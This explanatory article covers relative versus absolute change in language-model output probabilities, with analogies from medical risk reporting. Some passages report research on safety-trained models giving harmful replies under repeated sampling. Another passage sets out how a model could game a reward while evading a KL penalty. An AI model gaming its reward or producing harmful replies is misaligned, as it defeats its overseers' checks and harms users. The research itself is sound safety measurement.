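# Relative and absolute change when a prompt raises a near-zero output probability

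## What does a probability of one in a trillion mean for a language model's output?

A large language model is a program that continues text. Given a prompt, the text supplied by a user or developer, it computes a probability for every possible next fragment. A second program picks one fragment and adds it to the text, and the two programs repeat this until the reply ends. The reply is therefore a draw from a probability distribution, so the same prompt can lead to different replies.

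Most possible replies have a probability very close to zero. A change to the prompt can make one of them a million times more likely, say by raising its probability from one in a trillion to one in a million. Although the ratio between the two probabilities is huge, the difference is tiny, so the reply will still hardly ever appear. A probability of one in a trillion is common for a whole sentence but would be extraordinarily low for a single word.

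### Tokens, scores and logprobs

The fragments are called tokens. OpenAI's developer guide *Advanced usage* gives a rule of thumb that an English token is about four characters or three-quarters of a word, and it splits "ChatGPT is great!" into six tokens: "Chat", "G", "PT", " is", " great" and "!". Most models get their tokens from byte-pair encoding. *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (Vieira, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes how this method starts with single characters and merges pairs into bigger chunks according to a fixed list of rules. A model's vocabulary is the set of all tokens available to it.

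At each step the model computes a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. Scores can be negative, and they do not add up to anything in particular. A function called softmax turns them into probabilities. It raises the number e (about 2.718) to the power of each score, then divides each result by the sum of all the results. *Nondeterministic Stacks in Neural Networks* (2023) sets out the formula, which in slightly simpler notation is:

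p(a) = exp(score of a) / sum of exp(score) over every token in the vocabulary

Softmax never gives a token a probability of exactly zero, because e raised to any power is greater than zero, and the same is true of whole texts. Vieira and colleagues note that a softmax model gives some probability even to token sequences that could never occur in its training data, however large that data is. Computer arithmetic rounds the smallest numbers to zero, but in the common 32-bit format this happens only around 10⁻⁴⁵. It is therefore almost uninformative to say only that a model "can" produce some output, because in this sense it can produce any output.

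In softmax, the ratio between two tokens' probabilities depends only on the gap between their scores. A token that scores 27.6 below the leading token has about a trillionth of its probability. If the leading token has nearly all the probability, the lower-scoring token's probability is about one in a trillion, and a prompt that halves the gap to 13.8 raises it to about one in a million.

Numbers this small are awkward to write and to multiply, so researchers usually work with the logprob, the natural logarithm of the probability.

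| Probability | Logprob |
|---|---|
| 1 (certain) | 0 |
| 1 in 2 | −0.69 |
| 1 in 100 | −4.6 |
| 1 in a million | −13.8 |
| 1 in a trillion | −27.6 |

Each further tenfold drop in probability lowers the natural logarithm by another 2.3. Some papers, including Vieira and colleagues', use base-2 logarithms instead, which give −39.9 for one in a trillion, so figures are directly comparable only when they use the same base.

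Commercial services show only part of this information. According to *Create chat completion*, a reference page for one of OpenAI's programming interfaces, a token gets a real logprob only if it is among the 20 most likely at its position. Otherwise the interface returns −9999.0, a placeholder for "very unlikely". Treating that number as a measurement would give a probability of about 10⁻⁴³⁴², and any ratio computed from it would be meaningless. Newer models can reveal even less. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.4* restricts logprobs to requests that switch the model's reasoning off, and OpenAI's *model guidance* lists no way to do that in GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol. If the restriction also applies to those two models, users cannot see their logprobs at all.

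If a token were picked uniformly at random from a vocabulary of 200,000, each token would have a probability of 1/200,000, or 5 × 10⁻⁶. A token to which the model gives a probability of one in a trillion is five million times less likely than that. If a prompt makes the token a million times likelier, its probability rises to one in a million, which is still five times lower than in a random pick.

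A token can be less likely than it would be in a uniform random draw and still be more likely than most other tokens. When a model is confident, a few tokens may have 99.99% of the probability, leaving the roughly 200,000 others to share 0.01%. Those others then average about 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ each, so a token with a probability of one in a million is well above their average.

### Why every long text is improbable

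The probability of an exact text, called its string probability, is the product of each token's probability given the prompt and all earlier tokens, times the probability of stopping after the last token. Logprobs are added instead of multiplied. Because no factor is greater than one, a text can never be more probable than the output starting with its opening tokens.

The product of the token probabilities shrinks fast as a text gets longer. If the tokens have a geometric average probability of one half, which is high given the size of the vocabulary, a 100-token text has a probability of about 8 × 10⁻³¹. Forty such tokens, or roughly 30 words, are enough to reach one in a trillion, and twenty are enough to reach one in a million. A sentence that no reader would find odd can therefore easily have a probability of one in a trillion.

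*LLM Probability Concentration* (Yang, Li and Holtzman, 2025) helps show how realistic a probability of one half per token is. It measured the branching factor, the effective number of plausible next tokens at each step, which would stay at 2 in the coin-toss example. At the start of an output, the branching factor could be about 12 in a base model, which has learned only to continue text, and 1.2 in the aligned version, which has had further training to follow instructions and behave safely. Over whole outputs, alignment typically cut the branching factor by a factor of two to five.

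One half is therefore too low for many aligned models. But even if the branching factor stayed at 1.2, a typical 100-token reply would have a probability of about one in 80 million. The measurements also leave out the least likely tokens at each step, so the true probability would be a little lower. Whatever the model produces at that length will usually have been very improbable beforehand.

The same text can come from different sequences of tokens. For example, "thanks" might be one token or three ("tha", "n" and "ks"). Vieira and colleagues found hundreds of possible encodings for the short string "Hello, world". The probability of a text is the total over all its encodings, but common practice is to count only the standard one, which was also the most likely in their example. A published string probability is therefore usually a slight underestimate.

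### One wording and many wordings

People usually want to know whether a model gives the right answer, or helps with something it should refuse, rather than whether it produces one exact wording. The probability of such a behaviour, its behaviour probability, is the sum of the string probabilities of all the wordings that count as that behaviour.

Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, use the question of which nation in North America has the most people. Correct answers include "USA", "United States" and "U.S. of A.". Suppose, with invented figures, that a model gives these probabilities to complete replies:

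| Reply | String probability |
|---|---|
| United States | 0.50 |
| USA | 0.25 |
| United States of America | 0.15 |
| U.S. of A. | 0.000001 |

The last reply has a probability of one in a million, yet the model names the right country at least 90% of the time. Confusing the probability of one wording with the probability of the answer it expresses causes errors. Holtzman and colleagues report that GPT-3, a 2020 model from OpenAI, ranked "USA" above "Canada" for this question but ranked "Canada" above "U.S. of A.". The wrong country ranked above "U.S. of A." because "Canada" is a more common string.

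Probabilities near zero add up in the same way. If a million wordings of a harmful answer each have a probability of one in a trillion, the behaviour has a probability of one in a million. With a billion such wordings, the probability is one in a thousand. A billion is a small number compared with the number of possible texts. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* that the 50,257 tokens of GPT-2, a small model from 2019, allow about 10⁴⁷ sequences of ten tokens. Researchers have to estimate a behaviour's probability because there are too many wordings to list and add up.

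Somebody also has to decide which wordings count. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) use a second model as a judge to score each reply for harmfulness from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25. They count a score of 0.75 or more as harmful. If the threshold were 0.5, the same model's probability of giving a harmful reply would be the same or higher.

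Grouping answers by meaning involves similar choices, and a behaviour's probability is only as definite as the rule that settles them. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024), Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues put two answers in one group if each implies the other, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as the same answer. Their method separated "1998" from "1 October 1998" as the launch date of a television service, although both were right for most purposes.

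### How probabilities become text

Softmax produces the probabilities, and the decoding settings determine how the program that picks tokens uses them. In plain sampling, the program draws each token at random in proportion to its probability. A reply with a string probability of one in a million then appears, on average, once in a million sampled replies.

A figure of one in a trillion is incomplete without the temperature, which changes the probabilities before the program samples a token. The program divides every score by the temperature and then applies softmax, so a temperature of 1 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, a lower value favours the leading tokens, and a higher value flattens the distribution. OpenAI's interface accepts values from 0 to 2. At a temperature of 2, a score gap of 27.6 shrinks to 13.8, and a token that had a trillionth of the leading token's probability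 now has a millionth of it. The rare token's own probability rises by less than a factor of a million, because the other trailing tokens gain as well.

Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, so in principle the same prompt gives the same reply every time, and every other reply has an effective probability of zero. In practice, small differences in hardware and software can still change the reply.

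A greedy test can miss harmful replies that appear when a model is sampled many times. Angell and colleagues gave five small safety-trained models 313 harmful requests with no jailbreak wording. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful greedy reply to 1.6% of the requests, but when the researchers drew 10,000 samples per request at temperature 1, it gave at least one harmful reply to 74.0% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%. The higher figures include requests that produced only one harmful reply in 10,000 samples, so they don't mean that most replies were harmful.

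Many systems also truncate the distribution. As Yang, Li and Holtzman describe, these systems drop the unlikely tokens at each step, then rescale the rest so that their probabilities add up to one. In the common version called nucleus sampling, or top_p, a setting of 0.9 keeps only the most likely tokens that together hold 90% of the probability. Truncation gives the dropped tokens a probability of exactly zero, which softmax never does. If a prompt raises a token's probability from one in a trillion to one in a million, the token will still almost always be dropped, and the user will see no change.

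Long strings behave differently because truncation applies to one token at a time. A 40-token sentence whose tokens each have a probability of one half passes a 90% cut, even though the whole sentence has a probability of about one in a trillion. The cut removes a text with the same total probability if that text is rare because of a single extremely unlikely token.

The default random sampler in JAX, a widely used library for numerical computing, is biased for events rarer than about one in ten million when it works with 32-bit numbers, according to the library's documentation. A token with a softmax probability of one in a trillion may therefore not appear at that rate, even over an enormous number of draws. A slower mode lowers the limit to about one in 100 trillion.

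### What a prompt changes

A prompt changes the text on which every probability depends, and so changes the distribution over replies, without changing the model's parameters. The baseline probability, p0, is the probability of an output without the prompt or change under study. The prompted probability, p1, is the probability of the same output with it. Each distribution adds up to one, so if a prompt makes some replies more likely, it must make others less likely.

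Small changes to the text a model is given can greatly change the probabilities of its outputs. Angell and colleagues found that rewording a request, with no attempt to get around the model's training, could shift the probability of a harmful reply by several orders of magnitude. Yang, Li and Holtzman had a small aligned model insert single words into a larger base model's output wherever the base model's predictions were uncertain. Most of the insertions came early, and afterwards the base model's branching factor fell towards the low values typical of aligned models.

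Part of the reason is that a string's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so modest shifts compound. The 40-token sentence from earlier, with a probability of one half per token, has an overall probability of about one in a trillion. A prompt can make it a million times likelier by raising the average token's probability from 0.50 to 0.71, which makes a predictable sentence somewhat more predictable. For a single token to have the same p0 and p1, its own probability must rise from one in a trillion to one in a million. That takes a shift of 13.8 in its score relative to the rest, and the token is still less likely than it would be in a uniform random draw from the vocabulary.

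## How can an output become a million times likelier and still almost never appear?

A millionfold increase multiplies the output's original probability, so an output that was extremely rare can still be very rare afterward. The closer the original probability is to zero, the smaller the absolute change from the same relative increase.

### Four measures of the same change

There are four common ways to compare a baseline probability p0 with a prompted probability p1:

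- absolute change = p1 − p0
- ratio = p1 / p0
- log-ratio = ln(p1 / p0) = ln p1 − ln p0
- odds ratio = [p1 / (1 − p1)] / [p0 / (1 − p0)]

The absolute change is the extra share of replies that contain the output, often stated in percentage points. A rise from one in a trillion to one in a million is about 0.0001 percentage points. The ratio is the factor by which the output's share has grown. Higgins, Li and Deeks (2024) call these measures the risk difference and the risk ratio in *Choosing effect measures and computing estimates of effect*, a handbook chapter for reviewers of medical trials.

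The log-ratio is the difference between the output's two logprobs. Natural logarithms give it in nats, and base-2 logarithms give it in bits, where each bit is one doubling. The log-ratios of successive changes add, so two successive thousandfold increases total 6.9 + 6.9 = 13.8 nats. An increase and a decrease by the same factor have log-ratios of equal size and opposite sign. As Higgins and colleagues point out, a halving and a doubling should cancel, yet the ordinary average of 0.5 and 2 is 1.25. Their natural logarithms, −0.69 and 0.69, average to zero.

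The effects of separate edits to a prompt can add up in nearly the same way. In *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors*, Oyama, Takase and Shimodaira (2026) tested 552 models on fixed replies. They repeated the prompt, added the phrase "Let's think step by step", or did both. Across the models, the change in average logprob from both edits together had a correlation of 0.987 with the sum of the changes from each edit alone.

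The odds of an output are the probability that it appears divided by the probability that it doesn't. A probability of 0.5 means odds of 1, and a probability of 0.95 means odds of 19. The odds ratio is the prompted odds divided by the baseline odds.

The following table gives all four measures for three changes.

| Change in probability | Absolute change | Ratio | Log-ratio | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
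| 10⁻¹² to 10⁻⁶ | about 0.000001 | 1,000,000 | 13.8 nats (19.9 bits) | 1,000,001 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.2 | 1.5 | 0.41 nats (0.58 bits) | 2.25 |
| 10⁻⁶ to 0.5 | 0.499999 | 500,000 | 13.1 nats (18.9 bits) | 999,999 |

The rise from 0.4 to 0.6 multiplies the probability by only 1.5, but it adds about 200,000 times as much probability as the rise from 10⁻¹² to 10⁻⁶. A user would see the output in about 20 more of every 100 replies. The rise from 10⁻⁶ to 0.5 has half the ratio of the rise from 10⁻¹² to 10⁻⁶, but it takes the output from almost never appearing to appearing in about half of all replies.

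A simple formula connects the ratio to the absolute change:

absolute change = p0 × (ratio − 1)

The absolute change therefore depends on both the ratio and the baseline. With a ratio of a million, the absolute change is about one in a million for a baseline of 10⁻¹², one in a thousand for a baseline of 10⁻⁹, and almost 1 for a baseline of 10⁻⁶.

The ratio also depends on whether one counts the replies that contain the output or those that don't. When the output's probability rises from 10⁻¹² to 10⁻⁶, the probability that it does not appear falls from 0.999999999999 to 0.999999, so the ratio is 0.999999 instead of a million. Higgins and colleagues note that switching from one count to the other can change the risk ratio substantially, but only reverses the sign of the absolute change and inverts the odds ratio.

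### Why only rare outputs can show a huge ratio

The logarithm of a probability falls without limit as the probability approaches zero, so the probabilities below one in a million cover an infinite range on a logarithmic scale. An output can therefore become many times likelier and still have a probability below one in a million.

A probability of one in a trillion must double about 20 times to reach one in a million, then about 19 more times to reach one half. The first 20 doublings add a total of about one millionth, while the final doubling, from a quarter to a half, adds 0.25, about 250,000 times as much.

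No probability can exceed 1, so the ratio of the new probability to the baseline cannot exceed 1 divided by the baseline. Chao, Wu and colleagues give limits of 10 for a baseline of 0.1, 2 for a baseline of 0.5 and 1.25 for a baseline of 0.8 in *The Upper Limits of Risk Ratios and Recommendations for Reporting Risk Ratios*. They also simulated groups of 10,000 people in which a risk factor was supposed to make a disease five times likelier. The observed ratio was close to 5 with a baseline of 0.05, but about 2 with a baseline of 0.5, because everyone with the risk factor had the disease.

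A prompt can make an output a million times likelier only if the output's probability without the prompt is one in a million or lower. You can't tell from the ratio alone whether the output is still rare with the prompt.

The ceiling of 100% also makes it risky to apply a ratio from one output to another. A prompt that multiplies the probability of a one-in-a-trillion output by a million cannot do the same for an output that already appears in 1% of replies, because that probability can rise at most 100-fold. Higgins and colleagues give the same warning about applying a trial's risk ratio to patients with a higher baseline risk.

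The highest possible ratio can be far greater for one wording than for the behaviour it belongs to. In the earlier invented example, the reply "U.S. of A." had a baseline probability of one in a million, so its ratio could be as high as a million. The model already named the right country 90% of the time, so the ratio for a correct answer could not exceed 1.11. A behaviour's ratio is the average of its wordings' ratios, weighted by their baseline probabilities, so a very rare wording usually has little effect on it.

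The baseline can be exactly zero when a decoding setting removes unlikely tokens. The ratio is then undefined because it divides by zero, but the absolute change is still defined and equals p1.

### Why odds do not solve the problem

Odds have no upper limit, so the odds ratio avoids the ceiling of 1/p0. Williams (2022), in *On Suspicious Coincidences and Pointwise Mutual Information*, shows how much the ceiling can matter. Pointwise mutual information is the log of the ratio between how often two events occur together and how often they would if they were independent. Williams kept the odds ratio at 16 and varied how common the events were. When both events had a probability of one half, the log-ratio was 0.678 bits, a ratio of 1.6. When both had a probability of one in a thousand, it was 3.958 bits, a ratio of about 15.5, because rare events leave the ratio more "headroom", in Williams's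 word.

Near zero, however, the odds ratio and the ordinary ratio are almost equal. The odds are p / (1 − p), and when p is tiny, dividing it by 1 − p barely changes it. A probability of one in a million corresponds to odds of 0.000001000001, so the rise from 10⁻¹² to 10⁻⁶ has a ratio of 1,000,000 and an odds ratio of 1,000,001.

The odds ratio can even hide a difference that the ordinary ratio partly shows. In the table, the rise from 10⁻¹² to 10⁻⁶ has an odds ratio of 1,000,001 and the rise from 10⁻⁶ to 0.5 has an odds ratio of 999,999, although the second rise is about half a million times as large in absolute terms.

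Under softmax, a prompt that adds a fixed amount to one token's score and leaves the other scores alone multiplies that token's odds by e raised to that amount. An increase of 13.8 multiplies the odds by about a million, whatever the token's starting probability. It can raise that probability from 10⁻¹² to 10⁻⁶, from 10⁻⁶ to one half, or from one half to 0.999999. The increase noticeably changes how often the token appears only if the starting probability is close enough to one half.

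### How length inflates the ratio

As the earlier 40-token example showed, modest increases compound over a long text. The ratio for the whole text is the product of its tokens' ratios, so the average token needs only this increase:

ratio per token = (ratio for the whole text)^(1 / number of tokens)

| Length of text | Ratio per token for a millionfold increase |
|---|---|
| 1 token | 1,000,000 |
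| 10 tokens | 3.98 |
| 40 tokens | 1.41 |
| 100 tokens | 1.15 |
| 1,000 tokens | 1.014 |

A 100-token text becomes a million times more likely if the probability of each token rises by about 15%. If the text starts at a probability of one in a trillion, its tokens have a geometric average probability of 0.76. Raising that average to 0.87 raises the text's probability to one in a million.

A prompt can make an ordinary reply far more than a million times likelier. Oyama and colleagues took 10,000 pairs of prompts and replies from Tulu 3, a public training dataset, and compared each reply's logprob after its own prompt with its logprob after an empty prompt. For one eight-billion-parameter model trained on example replies, the proper prompt raised the logprob by 97.3 nats on average, a ratio of about 2 × 10⁴². The average logprob with the prompt was still −125.7, a probability of about 3 ×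 10⁻⁵⁵. The replies suited their prompts, but each had a tiny probability because the model had an enormous number of other wordings available.

The same experiment shows that the ratio can rise while the probability falls. A later version of the model was trained further with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of better and worse replies. In that version, the prompt's average effect was slightly larger, at 99.6 nats, but the average logprob with the prompt was lower, at −149.7. The typical ratio had grown about tenfold, while the replies had become about 26 billion times less likely. Comparing only the ratios would wrongly suggest that the later version was more likely to give these replies.

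Length causes a similar problem in DPO, which compares the model in training with a frozen copy and adds up the log-ratios of a reply's tokens. *Limite 1B* (2026), a technical report on a language model, notes that the gap between a better and a worse reply therefore partly reflects their lengths. The model's developers divide each sum by the number of tokens. *LaSeR* (2025), a study of how models can assess their own answers, plots these sums for 32 attempts at one competition mathematics problem. The sum tended to rise as each attempt went on, and longer attempts tended to finish with higher totals. Because wrong solutions to such problems are generally longer than correct ones, a high total did not reliably indicate a good solution.

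Length does not always have such a strong effect. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reports earlier findings that DPO's summed log-ratio correlated only weakly with length on the kind of preference data used in training, but substantially on replies sampled from the trained model. The sum grows with length when tokens gain probability on average, but if some gain and others lose, the changes can cancel.

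Even a single token, which has no other tokens to share the increase with, can become far likelier and stay rare. *LaSeR* deliberately uses a token whose probability at the end of a solution is about e⁻²³, or one in ten billion, and trains the model to make it about 22,000 times likelier after a correct solution. The new probability is still only about two in a million, so the token should almost never appear in a reply, but a program with access to the logprobs can read the increase as a score for correctness.

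With a different setting, the target would be about 485 million times the original probability, or roughly 5%. *LaSeR* warns that a probability this high would interfere with training the model to reason. Both targets are enormous multiples of the original probability, but only the higher one would noticeably change what the model writes.

### What happens when the log-ratio is averaged

The Kullback-Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, measures how far one whole probability distribution is from another. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, give the standard definition. With P as the prompted distribution and Q as the baseline distribution, it is:

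KL(P‖Q) = sum over every output x of P(x) × ln(P(x) / Q(x))

Each output's log-ratio is weighted by its prompted probability. An output whose probability rises from 10⁻¹² to 10⁻⁶ has a log-ratio of 13.8 nats but contributes only 10⁻⁶ × 13.8, or about 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ nats. With the same log-ratio, an output would need a prompted probability of about 7% to contribute one nat.

The sum also includes the other outputs, which must lose the probability that the rare output gains. Yang and colleagues, in their work on estimating rare events, split the divergence exactly into three parts, which come from changes in the event's total probability, among the wordings inside the event, and among the outputs outside it. If the outputs outside the event all shrink in proportion, and the wordings inside it keep their relative shares, the outside outputs contribute about −10⁻⁶ nats. The total divergence is then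 about 1.28 × 10⁻⁵ nats. A real prompt usually changes the relative probabilities of common outputs too, which can make the total much larger, but the rare output's own contribution stays the same.

On the same assumptions, a rise from 0.4 to 0.6 gives a divergence of about 0.081 nats, over 6,000 times that of the rise from 10⁻¹² to 10⁻⁶. A rise from 10⁻⁶ to 0.5 gives about 6.2 nats, although its log-ratio is slightly smaller than that of the rise from 10⁻¹² to 10⁻⁶. Reversing the comparison, so that the weights come from the baseline distribution, reduces the divergence for the rise from 10⁻¹² to 10⁻⁶ to about 10⁻⁶ nats.

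Differences between language models are usually far larger. *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (Kishino, Takase and colleagues, 2025) estimated a median divergence of 0.40 bits per byte of text between base models and versions with further training. The texts averaged 972 bytes, which gives about 270 nats per text, or roughly 20 million times 1.28 × 10⁻⁵ nats. Even versions of a model saved 1,000 steps apart late in training differed by about 0.01 to 0.05 bits per byte, or at least 6 nats per text. These figures compare models rather than prompts, but they indicate how easily a millionfold change in one output can go unnoticed in an average over all outputs.

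Weighting by probability can also reverse a comparison. Williams uses historical data on smallpox in Sheffield, in which about 12% of people were unvaccinated. The log-ratio for being unvaccinated and dying was 2.3 bits. When Williams adjusted the figures so that half the people were unvaccinated, without changing the odds ratio, this log-ratio fell to 0.87 bits. But the probability-weighted average log-ratio over all four combinations of vaccination and survival rose from 0.108 to 0.205 bits.

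The divergence can be large even when the baseline probability is tiny. Kwa and colleagues consider a text with a logprob of about −1,340 under Meta's Llama 2-chat, or a probability of about 10⁻⁵⁸². If a modified model produced that text 1% of the time and otherwise behaved like the original, the divergence would be 13.35 nats. The text contributes this much because 1% is a substantial probability and the log-ratio is very large.

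Two versions of a model can have a tiny KL divergence and still differ greatly in their average consequences. Developers often penalise KL divergence to keep a model close to its earlier version while they train it to earn a higher reward, a numerical score for its replies. Kwa and colleagues prove that this penalty can fail if the reward is heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme scores are not rare enough. The model can then give slightly more probability to a few outputs with enormous scores, which raises its average reward by any amount while the divergence approaches zero. They did not observe this failure, and the reward models they tested appeared to be light-tailed.

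## What has medicine learned about relative and absolute risk?

Medicine has distinguished relative from absolute changes in risk for decades, because many diseases are rare and many drugs and hazards multiply their risk by some factor. Medical writers call the baseline probability the baseline risk, the ratio the relative risk, and the absolute change the risk difference. They have evidence on how people react to each measure, and have long argued about what each is for.

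### The 1995 pill scare

On 19 October 1995, Britain's Committee on Safety of Medicines warned that "third-generation" contraceptive pills, which contained one of two newer hormones, carried about twice the risk of blood clots in the veins as older pills. *Making sense of health statistics* (Gigerenzer, 2009) gives the figures behind the warning. About 1 in 7,000 women on the previous generation of pills had a clot, compared with 2 in 7,000 on the third generation. The risk ratio was 2, a relative increase of 100%, and the absolute increase was 1 in 7,000, or about 0.014 percentage points.

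The Independent reported that thousands of women stopped taking the pill, although the official advice was to finish the current course and see a doctor. Pregnancy raises the risk of clots more than either kind of pill does, so women who stopped and then became pregnant increased the risk they were trying to avoid.

The best-known estimate is that the scare led to 13,000 additional abortions in England and Wales in the following year. Gigerenzer takes this figure from a 1999 article by A. Furedi on the scare's public health implications. The Independent's story estimated 10,000 extra abortions and 30,000 extra conceptions. All such figures depend on a guess about what would have happened without the warning.

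Del Bono, Francesconi and Best (2011), in *Health information and health outcomes*, tried to make that guess more reliable. They compared women already pregnant when the warning came out with women who conceived just afterwards, assuming the two groups were otherwise alike. In the five months after the warning, conceptions rose by more than 7% and abortions by more than 9%. Most of the effect was among women under 25 and women of lower socioeconomic status.

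Gigerenzer argues that the panic would have been smaller if the committee and the media had reported the absolute increase. That is plausible, but the episode cannot prove it. Del Bono and colleagues measured the combined effect of the warning and its enormous press coverage, and no comparable group of women heard the same news in absolute terms.

An extra risk of 1 in 7,000 would still mean about 143 more clots for every million women who took the newer pills instead of the older ones, which a drug regulator has good reason to prevent. Researchers disagreed about whether the increase was real. Del Bono and colleagues write that later evidence disproved the original studies, while Hollander, in *Most Refined Analysis to Date Confirms Link*, describes an analysis of a large British database that supported them. In that analysis, pill users had fewer clots after the scare than would be expected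 if they had kept using the newer pills at the old rate.

A doubling can be a small or a large absolute change. Gaissmaier and Gigerenzer (2008), in *Statistical illiteracy undermines informed shared decision making*, point out that "100%" would also be correct if the number of women with clots had risen from 1,000 to 2,000 in every 7,000, instead of from 1 to 2. The absolute change would then have been a thousand times larger.

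### How the format changes people's judgements

Unlike the pill scare, experiments can vary the wording while keeping the effect the same. In *Presenting the improved possibility for staying well might be better*, primary care doctors imagined being a 55-year-old woman who could take a drug for ten years. Some read that the drug would cut the risk of dying from cardiovascular disease by 50%, and 68% of them (90 of 132) said they would take it. Others read that it would raise the chance of avoiding such a death from 98% to 99%, and only 18% of them (25 of 136) said they would take it. Both groups read about the same effect, a fall in risk from 2% to 1%.

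The gap was wider in a second example, which described a 60-year-old man at high risk. When the doctors read about a 33% reduction in risk, 86% accepted the drug, compared with 16% when they read about the improved chance of avoiding an event.

These gaps of 50 and 70 percentage points are probably larger than the effect of relative wording alone, because one version was about dying or falling ill and the other was about staying well. The ratio again depends on which outcome is counted. Halving the risk of death here multiplies the chance of avoiding it by only 1.01.

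Other studies described the same benefit in different ways. According to *A methodological survey of the analysis, reporting and interpretation*, doctors are more inclined to prescribe a drug when told that it halves the risk of death than when told that it lowers the risk from 2% to 1%, or that they must treat 100 patients to prevent one death. The last figure is the "number needed to treat", which is 1 divided by the absolute change. For a prompt that raises an output's probability from one in a trillion to one in a million, the equivalent is about a million replies for each extra appearance of the output.

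People may be swayed by a relative figure even when they understand it. *Comparison between the standard and a new alternative format of the Summary-of-Findings tables* summarises a systematic review of experiments that presented risk reductions in different formats to health professionals, policy-makers and consumers. Participants understood relative reductions as well as absolute ones, and better than the number needed to treat, but they saw relative reductions as larger and found them more persuasive than either of the other formats.

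Many people have trouble with both relative and small absolute figures. Mammography screening is often said to cut deaths from breast cancer by 25%, which means that about 3 women in 1,000 die of it instead of 4. Gigerenzer reports that a third of 150 gynaecologists misread the percentage, with answers as high as 250 fewer deaths per 1,000 women. Gaissmaier and Gigerenzer cite studies in which 80% of a sample of female veterans, and 25% of physicians, could not convert 1 in 1,000 into 0.1%. Readers who struggle with that conversion will get little from an absolute change of "0.0001 percentage points", and "one more reply in a million" is easier to follow.

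Researchers draw different conclusions about how to report risk. *Helping Doctors and Patients Make Sense of Health Statistics*, a review by Gigerenzer and colleagues, recommends absolute risks instead of relative ones. Another option is to supply the missing baseline. *The Effect of Alternative Summary Statistics for Communicating Risk Reduction* cites a review in which people judged an effect more accurately when they saw the percentage affected with and without treatment. Those two percentages correspond to p1 and p0, and a reader who has both can calculate the relative or the absolute change.

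### Why smoking researchers preferred the ratio

Medical researchers rely heavily on ratios even though ratios easily mislead, partly because of the dispute over smoking in the 1950s. *On the Origin of Risk Relativism* (Poole, 2010) traces the preference to a 1959 paper by the statistician Jerome Cornfield and five colleagues.

By then, researchers had followed large groups of smokers and non-smokers and counted their deaths. Poole reprints figures that Hammond and Horn published in 1958 from a study of about 188,000 American men. The table below shows some of these figures in deaths per 100,000 person-years, where one person-year is one man followed for one year.

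| Cause of death | Smokers | Non-smokers | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lung cancer | 104 | 10 | 10.7 | 94 |
| Coronary artery disease | 879 | 516 | 1.7 | 363 |
| Cancers of the mouth, larynx and oesophagus | 7 | 2 | 3.3 | 5 |
| Other cancers of the digestive system | 122 | 90 | 1.4 | 32 |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 22 | 11 | 1.9 | 10 |
| Accidents, violence and suicide | 95 | 101 | 0.9 | −6 |

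Some ratios and differences do not quite match the death rates shown, because the rates are rounded.

Coronary disease has the largest difference, even though lung cancer has by far the largest ratio. If smoking caused both associations, it killed almost four times as many of these men through coronary disease as through lung cancer. The baseline death rate among non-smokers was about 50 times as high for coronary disease as for lung cancer, so a much smaller ratio produced many more deaths.

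The choice of measure mattered because sceptics doubted that smoking caused any of these deaths. Joseph Berkson, a medical statistician, looked at the absolute differences and saw smoking associated with a long list of unrelated diseases. He thought it more likely that the studies were flawed, and asked, "What disease does cigarette smoking not cause?" The ratios made the association look much more specific to lung cancer, for which the other evidence was also strongest. Ronald Fisher, a founder of modern statistics, raised a different objection, suggesting that some inherited trait might make people more likely both to smoke and to get lung cancer.

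Cornfield and colleagues gave a rule that textbooks still repeat. Relative measures help researchers judge whether an association is causal, and absolute measures show how much a known cause matters for public health.

Their main argument was mathematical. Suppose that smoking has no effect on a disease, and that a hidden trait produces the whole association. Let f1 be the share of smokers who have the trait and f0 the share of non-smokers who have it. Let s be the risk of the disease without the trait, and d the extra risk that comes with the trait. Then:

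risk in smokers = s + f1 × d

risk in non-smokers = s + f0 × d

If s were zero, the ratio between the two risks would be exactly f1 / f0. Any risk that people have without the trait adds the same amount to both risks, which brings the ratio closer to 1. To explain a ratio of 10.7, the trait would therefore have to be at least 10.7 times as common among smokers as among non-smokers. If 5% of non-smokers had it, more than half of smokers would need to have it.

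Austin Bradford Hill, a British medical statistician, made a similar argument in less formal terms in 1965. Epidemiologists still use his list of nine considerations for judging causation, which begins with the strength of an association. *Assessing causality in epidemiology* quotes his argument that any other explanation for smokers' excess of lung cancer would have to be so closely tied to smoking that it "should be easily detectable". Hill, too, measured strength by the ratio, and he reserved the difference for calculating how many extra deaths smoking would cause.

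### Poole's objections

Poole accepts the mathematics but not the conclusion that only the ratio can test for a hidden cause. Subtracting the second line above from the first gives:

risk difference = (f1 − f0) × d

An extra risk cannot be more than 1, so the gap between the trait's frequency in smokers and in non-smokers must be at least as large as the risk difference. Cornfield and colleagues reached the equation behind this bound but wrote that it led to "no useful conclusion". Poole notes that they stopped one step short of a second test.

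The second test would have been useful for coronary disease. Abraham Lilienfeld, one of Cornfield's co-authors, had looked for psychological differences between smokers and non-smokers. The "neurotic" trait most strongly linked to smoking was a very frequent urge to smash things for no good reason. It appeared in 18 of 903 smokers and 7 of 903 non-smokers, a ratio of 2.6. That was far too low to explain the ratio for lung cancer, but it might explain the ratio of 1.7 for coronary disease.

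The difference gives another answer, which is that bad temper could not account for smokers' higher risk of dying from coronary disease. The trait was only 1.2 percentage points more common in smokers, while their risk of coronary death over the 44 months of the American study was 1.3 percentage points higher. The two numbers are close, but the test already assumes the strongest possible effect of bad temper. The trait could produce a 1.2-point gap in deaths only if every man with it died of coronary disease within 44 months and no man without it did.

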